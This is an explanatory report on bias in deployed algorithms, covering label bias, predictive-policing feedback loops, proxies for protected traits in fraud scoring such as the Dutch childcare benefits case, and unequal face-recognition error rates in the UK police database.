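Sources disagree on whether the tool was lawful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that it broke no regulator's rule. But in October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the tool did not discriminate or to stop using it. Their letter, an accusation rather than a court's finding, called the results unlawful in the state, "whether intentional or not", according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

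Developers can run the same test themselves if they have health records to compare with the scores. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, ran it on two of its diagnosis-based models for Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, and found no sign of racial bias. The result deserves some caution because the firm was checking its own products, but it suggests that risk scores need not have this fault.

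### When nobody recorded the right outcome

The hospital could predict illness instead of cost because it had records of both. Employers and universities often have only people's judgements of past applicants, and they never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much bias a model learns from such judgements. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as correct. They then added a known bias by raising men's scores and lowering women's by the same average amount, and trained models on the altered scores. They didn't give the models the applicants' sex, but the inputs were numbers that a language model had produced from the application documents, and sex could be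 predicted almost perfectly from those numbers.

The models reproduced nearly all of the added bias. By the paper's formula, a bias of one point for men and one point against women adds about 1.8 points to the advantage an application gains when someone rewrites it to look male instead of female. Without the added bias, the models slightly favoured women.

The effect of a biased target also depends on the inputs. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that biased labels did more damage in datasets with strong proxies for the protected trait. Where proxies were weak, as in the COMPAS data, even the most heavily biased labels made no significant difference to the paper's measure of fairness.

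Isley and colleagues use this to build a remedy that doesn't need a better target. They wrote hundreds of criteria on such things as coursework, grades, work experience and references, and had a language model score each application against each criterion. A model trained on those scores alone chose higher-quality classes with smaller gaps between groups. The method still depends on the criteria. A criterion based on references could reintroduce the bias if referees describe equally good men and women differently. The experiment also used artificial bias, and real admissions officers may be unfair in less regular ways.

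### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. It predicts recorded crime, and those patrols affect which crimes get recorded.

Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but past records show 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second because police used to visit the first more often. A patrol finds ten crimes a week wherever it goes, and nobody else reports any. If the commander always sends the patrol to the district with more records, this happens:

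| | First district | Second district | First district's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 10 weeks | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| After 50 weeks | 560 | 40 | 93% |

Dividing the patrol's time in proportion to the records, a seemingly more cautious approach, never shows the police that the districts are alike. The patrol finds six crimes a week in the first district and four in the second, so the first district's share stays at 60% indefinitely and each week's figures seem to confirm the division.

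Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this effect in drug crime in Oakland, California. They used a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the rest of the city.

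The researchers then ran the records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor, for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, though their estimated drug use was about the same. This disparity came from a pattern already in the records, not from a feedback loop. To study feedback, the researchers assumed police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. Over the year, the difference in predicted crime between the targeted areas and the others kept growing.

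No police officer in Oakland acted on these forecasts. The Markup (2021), an American news organisation, points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent studies were scarce because vendors had not released their data. PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac say they chose drugs because health surveys provide a check on police records that is missing for most other crimes. They respond to the objection that people also use drugs away from home by saying that most use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. The simulation is good evidence that an algorithm can pass on a skewed record, but it doesn't show how much extra crime real patrols would have recorded, because the 20% increase was an assumption.

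### A proof and a remedy

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that the loop can arise even when police record crime honestly. Their model is an urn in which each ball represents a recorded crime and its colour represents the district. Every day someone draws a ball to decide which district the only officer will visit, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, a new ball of the same colour goes in.

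When two districts have equal crime, each one's long-run share of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck. If the first district starts with 60 balls and the second with 40, the first has roughly a 95% chance of ending up with between 50% and 70% of the patrols. If crime differs even slightly, so that the officer finds it on 10% of visits to the first district and 11% of visits to the second, the second will eventually get every patrol.

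Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues used estimated drug use in two Oakland districts to calculate that the busier one should get 56.7% of patrols. When only crimes discovered by patrols counted, that district ended up with all the patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally, their formula gives it about 60%, but this assumes that residents of both districts are equally likely to report crime.

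The remedy is to leave some of the discovered crimes out of the data, with a larger share left out in districts that police visit more often. In the example with 60 and 40 records, a patrol that divides its time in proportion finds six crimes a week in the first district and four in the second. Police would keep 40% of the crimes found in the first district and 60% of those found in the second, which leaves 2.4 a week in each. The new records then correctly show equal crime, and over time they outweigh the old ones.

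A police force could apply the filter without changing the software, because it works on the input data. In year-long simulations, the results of PredPol's algorithm varied widely from run to run without the filter. With it, they stayed near the correct shares, though they were still very noisy. The filter corrects for how often police visit a district but not for what they do there, so the records will still be skewed if officers search people more readily in one district than in another.

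### The Los Angeles trial

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) studied real patrols. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps with twenty small boxes to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a human analyst picked them on the others, but the officers did not know which had picked them. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

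The racial make-up of arrests hardly changed. Among the Black, Latino and white people police arrested, 41% were Black on both the analysts' days and the algorithm's days. The Latino share was 45% on the analysts' days and 46% on the algorithm's. Total arrests in each division did not change significantly either.

Inside the boxes, police made 326 arrests on the algorithm's days and 169 on the analysts' days, after an adjustment for the number of days. The algorithm's boxes also had more than twice as much reported crime, and arrests per crime did not rise. Black people made up 49% of those arrested in the boxes on the analysts' days and 56% on the algorithm's. With so few arrests, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial can't rule out a modest real difference either.

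The trial compared software with human analysts, so it cannot show that either treated people fairly. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this, as well as their lack of data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. The trial provides even less evidence about feedback. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, object that it did not examine where police end up after long use of the software. Software days and analyst days also alternated in the same divisions, so any skew that built up in the records could have affected both.

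Brantingham and colleagues chose crimes that victims usually report, and they warn that there may be reason for pessimism if a system uses arrests or focuses on crimes where police have more discretion. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the Oakland study, which dealt with drug crime. But relying on victims' reports can also skew predictions. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others in which districts where victims seldom reported crime received fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate. People in such districts would get less protection than they need.

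Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days in Baltimore to compare predictive software with the older practice of sending officers to places with many past crimes. Both produced feedback loops. The software was more accurate and less biased on average over the period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, including PredPol's algorithm trained on all recorded crime from 2018 and 2019, the loop sent more officers to white neighbourhoods.

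### What was visible on paper

Anyone who read a description of the health tool could have seen that it predicted spending. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, researchers had known for at least two decades that equally sick Black and white patients did not cost the same. A hospital could have calculated the $1,801 gap from its bills and diagnoses without any model. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026), in *Bias in AI systems*, recommend measuring label bias while a developer is still assembling the data and can easily change the target. Only measuring the size of the effect on selection required actual scores.

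Human ratings are harder to check for bias in advance. A plan for an admissions model will show that it will be trained to predict the opinions of past admissions officers, but without a better measure of applicants' ability, nobody can tell how biased those opinions were or against whom.

Criminologists have also known since at least the nineteenth century that police records omit much crime. A reviewer can spot the feedback loop just by asking whether a district's future records depend on how often police go there. If they do, the reviewer can work through the arithmetic of the two districts without writing any software. But the reviewer could not have worked out how fast the loop would run or which neighbourhoods it would favour, as the Baltimore result shows.

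Simulation can answer some of those questions before launch. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for studying the long-term fairness of such systems, includes predictive policing among its test cases. Semsar and colleagues recommend that cities run simulations with their own data. Baltimore's police started using predictive tools around 2018 without such an evaluation, about eight years before Semsar and colleagues published theirs.

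## Protected traits used openly or through proxies

Developers who worry about discrimination often start by deleting race or sex from the data. This prevents the most obvious disparate treatment but seldom removes the trait's influence, because postcodes, schools, hobbies and phrasing differ between groups and a model can use them as proxies. Some public bodies have instead given a model the protected trait itself. European welfare agencies have used both protected traits and proxies to decide whom to investigate for fraud.

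### What a postcode gives away

At a hypothetical bank, staff used to refuse 40% of Black applicants and 20% of equally creditworthy white applicants. A developer removes race from the data and trains a model to predict those refusals from postcode alone.

| | First postcode | Second postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 800 | 200 |
| White applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Refused by staff | 360 | 240 |
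| Refusal rate | 36% | 24% |

The model gives everyone in the first postcode a score of 36% and everyone in the second 24%. Black applicants average 33.6% and white applicants 26.4%. Deleting race narrows the gap from 20 points to 7.2, but the model still reproduces part of the staff's bias even though it has no record of who is Black.

Turning scores into decisions can widen the gap between Black and white applicants. With a threshold of 30%, the bank refuses everyone in the first postcode, which means 80% of its Black applicants and 20% of its white ones. Some of that increase comes from refusing more people overall. But even if the bank kept to 600 refusals and picked them at random within the first postcode, it would refuse 48% of Black applicants and 12% of white ones. The white residents of that postcode also lose out, because the model scores them like their neighbours.

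Inputs act as proxies to the extent that they predict the protected trait. To test this, the developer trains a second model to predict the trait from the other inputs and compares its accuracy on new cases with that of blind guessing. In this example, blind guessing would be right half the time, and guessing from postcode would be right 80% of the time. If each postcode were 95% one race, guessing from postcode would be right 95% of the time, and the gap in average scores would be 16.2 points, compared with the original 20.

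The comparison with guessing matters because a program that always answers "man" is right 90% of the time in a workforce that is 90% male. The inputs also have to be tested together, since a hobby, a school and a job title may each be weak predictors of a trait but predict it well in combination. In the admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues, sex was almost perfectly predictable from data that did not include it. Showing that the inputs predict a trait does not prove that the main model uses that information, so the developer still has to compare the model's outputs by group. Both checks need data on the trait for at least a sample of people, and many organisations have no such data.

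Deleting the proxies as well is a problem because many of them carry information the organisation legitimately needs. Employers want to consider work experience, for example, even though it can reveal an applicant's sex. Leaving out the trait can also do harm. Women with a high COMPAS score reoffended less often than men with the same score, and a court can correct for that only by taking sex into account.

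### Amazon's recruiting tool

Proxies are hardest to remove from text. In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five people familiar with it. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them on about 50,000 terms from past résumés.

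Those résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). By 2015 the team had noticed that the program did not rate candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The likely reason, according to Goodman's *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, is that a program looking for résumés like those of existing engineers will favour the kinds of people already there, and presumably few of Amazon's engineers had attended those colleges.

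The engineers edited the programs to treat these particular terms as neutral. But the programs also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", according to the Reuters report quoted in Superpunch's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Someone checking the inputs for signs of sex would probably not remove "executed". With tens of thousands of terms, removing the obvious proxies would not assure the engineers that the programs would not use others.

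Amazon gave up by early 2017 because of that uncertainty, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. This was probably not the only reason. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which carries the Reuters text, adds that the technology was returning results almost at random. Such a tool would have been of little use to Amazon even if it had treated women fairly.

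Accounts differ on how far Amazon used the tool. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. No figures exist for how many women lost a job because of it. The case is therefore good evidence of how a model picks up proxies, but it doesn't establish much about harm to applicants. Unusually, the developers found the fault themselves, about a year after they started.

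### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax office's model used nationality itself as an input, rather than a proxy for it. The office pays childcare benefits to about 583,000 households, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the national data protection authority. The benefits cover between a third and 96% of a family's childcare costs, and the poorest families have the highest share covered. The office pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later.

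In 2013 the Dutch tax authority's benefits office adopted a "risk classification model" to score childcare benefit applications and renewals for the likelihood of errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a self-learning system that included "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as a risk factor. Applicants who were not Dutch received higher scores. When the model selected someone, the office suspended their payments and an official investigated. The official could not see which facts had produced the score.

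The data protection authority reported in 2020 that the office had broken the law in three ways:

- It kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. It should have deleted them in 2014 but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).
- It used applicants' nationality in its search for organised fraud.
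- It used nationality in the risk model.

A parent's right to the benefit depends on living in the Netherlands lawfully, not on citizenship, according to a summary of the findings in Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. The tax office therefore did not need the nationality data, and the data protection authority called the processing discriminatory. According to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, the authority later fined the office €2.75 million, and the authority's chairman said that "unlawful processing with an algorithm" had violated the right to non-discrimination. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports a further fine of €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters.

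Amnesty went further and concluded that the model amounted to racial profiling. The office had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model. Outsiders also had trouble finding out what it did. In 2017 the office told the authority that it had no data on second nationalities, and did not correct this until 2019.

### The model, the rules and the officials

The algorithm only selected people for investigation, and people could also be selected in other ways. The worst damage to these families came after selection, though accounts of the scandal often blame the algorithm for everything that happened to them.

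| Stage | Who or what decided | Effect on families |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The model, or officials themselves | Suspended payments, with a higher risk for people who were not Dutch |
| Review of the file | Officials | A fraud label, however small the error |
| Amount to repay | A strict reading of the rules | Often everything the family had received |
| Terms of repayment | A blanket rule for debts above €3,000 | No repayment in instalments |

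In the third stage, small mistakes led to ruinous debts. If a poor family had childcare costs of €12,000, the state would pay €11,520 and the parents €480. Parents who paid only €400 of their share might have to repay the full €11,520. A rich family with the same costs and shortfall would have received about €4,000 and had to repay all of it. The rule did not mention income or origin, but it hit poorer families hardest, many of whom belonged to ethnic minorities.

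At the fourth stage, the office assumed without checking that anyone it had labelled a fraudster had acted with intent or gross negligence if they owed more than €3,000. It also had a motive to be harsh, because it had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection.

The timing also suggests causes outside the model. The government had been tightening enforcement since 2011, two years before the model came into use. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families whom officials suspected because they used the same childminding agency. Amnesty itself calls the model "a small but important" part of the scandal. Removing the nationality input would have changed the mix of people the model selected, but not how officials treated them. If the rules had been milder, people who were not Dutch would still have faced more suspended payments and questions than Dutch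 citizens, but far fewer of them would have lost their savings or homes.

### Compensation in 2026

The number of victims is still in dispute. The government had recognised 43,753 by the end of 2025, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to the lower house of parliament. This total includes families who came under suspicion for any reason, so it isn't a count of people the model harmed. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The whole operation had cost €6.9 billion, including a little over €1.7 billion in compensation paid at this stage.

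The total may also be far too high. The newspaper NRC found that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The government had treated parents as victims if the tax office stopped their benefit without first sending a letter giving them a chance to respond. Officials warned that many of these parents had received such letters. NRC relied on seven sources and internal emails and memos. Earlier in 2026, government auditors had confirmed that the records of the letters were accurate. The ministry did not explicitly deny the finding but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. If NRC is right, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised victims were actual victims.

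Many families are still waiting. The government finished almost all of its roughly 69,000 full assessments by the end of 2025 and aims to complete the financial compensation by the end of 2027, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage heersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim more. About 19,000 had done so by March 2026, and the government had settled 3,300 of those claims. Courts had set deadlines for the government to decide cases 17,937 times, and it had missed 14,083 of them.

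In September the responsible minister warned that the 2027 target was in danger. The foundation that handles many of the extra claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). On 2 December the country's highest administrative court found that it could not set a realistic deadline for overdue decisions on such claims, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026). It will keep giving the government a standard deadline of two weeks.

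### Rotterdam's fraud score

Rotterdam's welfare model used one protected trait openly and included proxies for another. From 2017 the city scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk and investigated those with the highest scores. Most authorities refuse to release such models, citing privacy or trade secrets. Rotterdam gave its model to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its partners, and accidentally included the training data, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023).

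The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations, according to a WIRED article republished by PS News (2023). Its inputs included age, sex and marital status. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* also lists addresses, mental health history and hobbies. The language inputs could act as a proxy for ethnicity, since people who speak poor Dutch are more likely to be immigrants.

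The journalists used the model and the data to rebuild the system and see how scores changed with different characteristics. Women and people with weaker Dutch received higher risk scores. In an account republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the journalists concluded that the system discriminated by sex and ethnicity. One of the people the system ranked as high risk was Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city investigated repeatedly.

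The conclusion about sex is more direct than the one about ethnicity because sex was an input, so an investigator can change it alone and see how the score changes. The effect on ethnic groups depends on how closely language skill correlates with ethnicity among Rotterdam's welfare recipients. If language matters for another reason, such as people misunderstanding the rules, the city would have a reason to explain the rules better, but a fraud investigation would be just as hard on the people selected.

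The model also seems to have performed poorly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom Lighthouse Reports (2023) consulted, described it as essentially "random guessing". Rotterdam had used it for about four years when it stopped in 2021, after auditors found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results.

### Fraud scoring in France, Sweden and Britain

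Similar evidence has since emerged elsewhere, though few outsiders have had as much access as the journalists in Rotterdam. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* cites Amnesty on models in Denmark and France that rated people as higher risk because of their nationality or low income.

France's family benefits agency scores households for the risk of overpayment. Code that campaigners obtained in 2023 showed that having a low income, being unemployed, receiving the minimum income benefit and receiving a disability allowance while working all raised the score. Poverty is not on the British or American lists of protected traits, but disability is, and receiving a disability allowance clearly indicates it. In October 2024 fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

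Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to choose which parents to check when they claimed benefits for staying at home with a sick child. In November 2024 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and its partners reported that the model disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree. This evidence has an advantage over most because the agency had also investigated a random sample of claims, which let researchers compare the people the model selected with claimants in general.

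Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of universal credit, the main working-age benefit. An internal analysis from February 2024, which campaigners obtained under freedom of information law, found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for race or sex. It saw no immediate concern about discrimination because an official makes the final decision on each claim. Human review is a weak safeguard against automation bias, and it doesn't help people who wait longer for money because the model flagged them for a check.

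### Whether the alternatives are worse

Authorities defend fraud scoring by comparing it with other ways of choosing whom to check, since they cannot check everyone. They argue that officials have prejudices of their own and that random checks find less fraud.

The first point is sound. Staff at the Dutch tax office, for example, also used nationality in fraud investigations outside the model, so removing the model would not have ended the practice. Whether a model is fairer than the officials it replaces has to be tested, and Amsterdam later tried to do this with a model designed to be fair.

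Random selection, by contrast, gives everyone the same chance of being picked, although the investigations that follow may be biased if officials question some people more harshly than others. It is also less efficient. For example, suppose an agency has 10,000 recipients in two equal groups, and 5% of each group receive money they are not entitled to. The agency can carry out 1,000 checks, and 15% of the people its model flags are receiving money they are not entitled to.

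| | Random checks | Checks chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Improper payments found | 50 | 150 |
| Blameless people checked, first group | 475 | 600 |
| Blameless people checked, second group | 475 | 250 |
| False positive rate, first group | 10% | 12.6% |
| False positive rate, second group | 10% | 5.3% |

Compared with random selection, the model finds three times as many improper payments and leads to checks on 100 fewer blameless people. Blameless people in the first group are nevertheless more likely to be checked, even though the agency could present the overall result as a gain for everyone. The reduction in unnecessary checks benefits only the second group.

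The agency can reply that it would need 3,000 random checks to find 150 improper payments, and that 30% of blameless people in both groups would face one, so even the first group is better off with the model. This argument holds only if the agency would really carry out the extra checks. If its budget allows only 1,000 checks either way, the first comparison is the relevant one.

The defence also assumes that the model works. If Mitchell was right about Rotterdam, the city treated people unequally without gaining the extra fraud detection that was supposed to justify it. If officials chose whom to investigate, past investigations cannot show whether a model works, because they reveal little about the people who were not investigated. An agency can test its model by also checking some people at random and comparing the results, as the Swedish sample made possible. The random checks would also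 show whether fraud is more common in the groups the model flags most.

The harm from unequal selection depends on what a check involves. Answering a short request for a missing document takes a blameless person an hour. In the Dutch system, payments to people selected for a check stopped at once, before anyone had found an error. In August 2025, five years after its first report, the Dutch data protection authority was still urging the tax office to draw up a plan for testing its automated selection tools (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

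## Unequal error rates in face recognition

Mistakes in face recognition are easier to count than mistakes in fraud models or crime forecasts, which learn from records that may be unfair. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so testers don't first have to argue about the right answer. Tests show that many systems make more mistakes with some groups than with others. British police chiefs learned in 2024 that their own system did this. They adopted a stricter threshold that greatly reduced the problem, but dropped that threshold a month later.

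### How software compares faces

Face recognition software finds the face in a picture and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that summarises its features. It then compares two templates to produce a similarity score, according to a summary of a parliamentary briefing on Russell Webster, a British criminal justice site. If the score is above a set threshold, the system reports a match. A phone that unlocks for its owner makes one comparison. Police trying to identify a stranger compare one picture, called the probe, with every image in a database and get back a list of the closest faces.

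Developers train a neural network on pictures of many people until two pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The network learns whichever features separate the people in the training set. If that set contains few Black women, the network learns less about what distinguishes one Black woman from another, and their templates end up close together. Two different Black women will then score above the threshold more often, which raises the group's false positive rate.

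Poor images mostly cause missed matches rather than false ones. Blur, bad light or an odd angle hides detail, so even a picture of the right person gets a low score. Police who work with blurry CCTV stills therefore have a reason to lower the match threshold, but doing so produces more false matches, most of all in groups whose templates lie close together.

A larger database also makes a false match more likely. If two strangers match by chance once in every 100 million comparisons, and each comparison is independent, a search of 19 million images would return at least one wrong person 17% of the time. If strangers matched once in every 10 million comparisons, the figure would be 85%.

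### Gender Shades and the re-audit

The first widely known measurements concerned a different task, guessing a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin type. Overall error rates ranged from about 6% to 12%, but they never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and were between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Developers could easily have missed the gap, because about 80% of the faces in one standard test collection and 86% in another were lighter-skinned.

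After the three companies updated their products, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and added two more companies.

| Error rate for darker-skinned women | First audit | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies from the first audit had improved, while the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, did about as badly as the others had at first. This suggests that being named in public prompted the improvements, since general progress in the field should have helped Amazon and Kairos too. However, five companies are too few to establish this.

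Amazon correctly objected that classifying faces by sex is not the same as identifying people. *Gender Shades* involved no database and no match threshold. An error rate of 35% in that study doesn't mean that police software would misidentify 35% of Black women, although people sometimes cite it that way.

### The American government's tests

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test, Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how well 189 algorithms identified people, using about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When the algorithms compared pairs of photographs, false positive rates were often 10 to 100 times higher for West African, East African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones. False negative rates varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

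In that report, many algorithms from Chinese developers did not have raised false positive rates for East Asian faces, which is consistent with the gap coming from the training data. A few of the algorithms built for searching databases showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so a police force that buys face recognition doesn't have to accept a large gap.

In NIST's more recent results, the best algorithms recognise the right person at similar rates across groups, but false positives remain a problem even near the top of the rankings. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists finding that the top-performing system in March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These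 are two extreme groups, and the higher rate may still be tiny. But a search of a national database involves millions of comparisons, so even a tiny rate can turn innocent people into suspects. Buyers therefore need the error rates of a specific algorithm at a specific threshold and database size, because general claims that modern face recognition is fair or biased are of little use to them.

### The British police database

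The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs that British police took of people in custody. The Home Office, the interior ministry, added a face search function in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the function reports around 25,000 searches a month.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the Home Office's own tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before the upgrade. The tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and performance that varied between racial groups. In winter 2023, ten years after the launch, the Home Office commissioned independent tests from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute.

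According to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, the laboratory shared draft findings of a possible bias in March 2024. Police chiefs heard about it in September 2024. Their national council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Ministers first learned of the bias that October.

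The public learned of the findings on 4 December 2025, 21 months after they were drafted. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of them only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this late notice disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

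### What the threshold changes

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, whose 401 volunteers were police cadets and people from acting and extras agencies. Testers searched for the volunteers' pictures among about 180,000 police custody photographs, divided equally between men and women of three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches the database also held a picture of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it didn't. The false positive rate here is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned anyone above the threshold.

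With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so it was very good at finding people who were in the database, whatever their group. Error rates differed between groups in searches for people who were not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
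| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, about 10% of searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a false match, compared with about 0.04% for white people. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so almost all the false matches for Black people were for women. An audit that compared only races, or only sexes, would have understated the error rate for Black women.

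The exact ratio between the groups' error rates is uncertain. The test included 60 Black women, and their error rate could be from about 5% to 15%, given the margin of error. The rate for the white group has a standard error as large as the rate itself. But a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The police have not disclosed their threshold, but published figures narrow the range. The government states that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's test, it did so at thresholds of about 0.8 and below, but not at 0.85. On those figures, the false positive rate for Black women at the police's setting would have been about 10% or more. In its summary, the government says only that some groups are more likely to appear wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

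Rates in real use will differ from those in the test. The national database is about a hundred times larger, which makes chance resemblances more likely, and CCTV stills are lower in quality than the volunteers' photographs. If Black women make up a smaller share of the national database than of the test database, every thousand images will contain fewer of them for the software to confuse with each other.

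### Who appears on the list

A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect because they resemble the unknown person in the probe image. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so who is at risk depends partly on whom the police are looking for.

The laboratory calculated what would happen if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them. White men would account for 69% of searches but, at a threshold of 0.7, only 29% of the strangers at the top of the list. Asian men would account for 7% of searches and 27% of the strangers, and Black women for 1% and 9%. White men would still be the largest group among those wrongly listed. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. The algorithm's bias still matters because the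 two effects combine. If police already search for one group disproportionately often, a high false positive rate for that group means that even more of its members are wrongly listed.

### The price of the higher threshold

The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%, according to police council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

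Out of every 100 searches, then, 42 stopped producing a lead. How serious this loss was depends on how many of those leads pointed to the right person, which neither the police nor the Home Office has published. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the share of correct matches by only about seven percentage points. The much steeper fall in practice has two likely causes. Poor images give low scores even to the right person, so the higher threshold probably removed some good leads. But many of the lost leads may have pointed to strangers, in which case the police lost little. A force could have found out by following up a random sample of the matches that scored between the old and new thresholds.

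The stricter setting also affects groups unequally. At 0.9 the software missed 2% of Asian volunteers who were in the database, 9% of white ones and 13% of Black ones. In a criminal investigation the person missed is usually the suspect, so a miss is unlikely to harm that person, though it might harm the victim. Police also use the search to identify missing and dead people, and in those cases a miss harms the person's family. The fairest setting for finding suspects may therefore be the wrong one for identifying missing people.

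The police chiefs raised the threshold within weeks of hearing about the bias. They could lower it again just as easily, and nobody outside the police had the authority to require the higher setting.

### The human check

The Home Office defends the system by pointing to human review. The government's *Summary* explains that a trained operator looks at each possible match, an investigating officer then reviews it, and both must seek other evidence before acting. It adds that the algorithm makes no decisions. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database.

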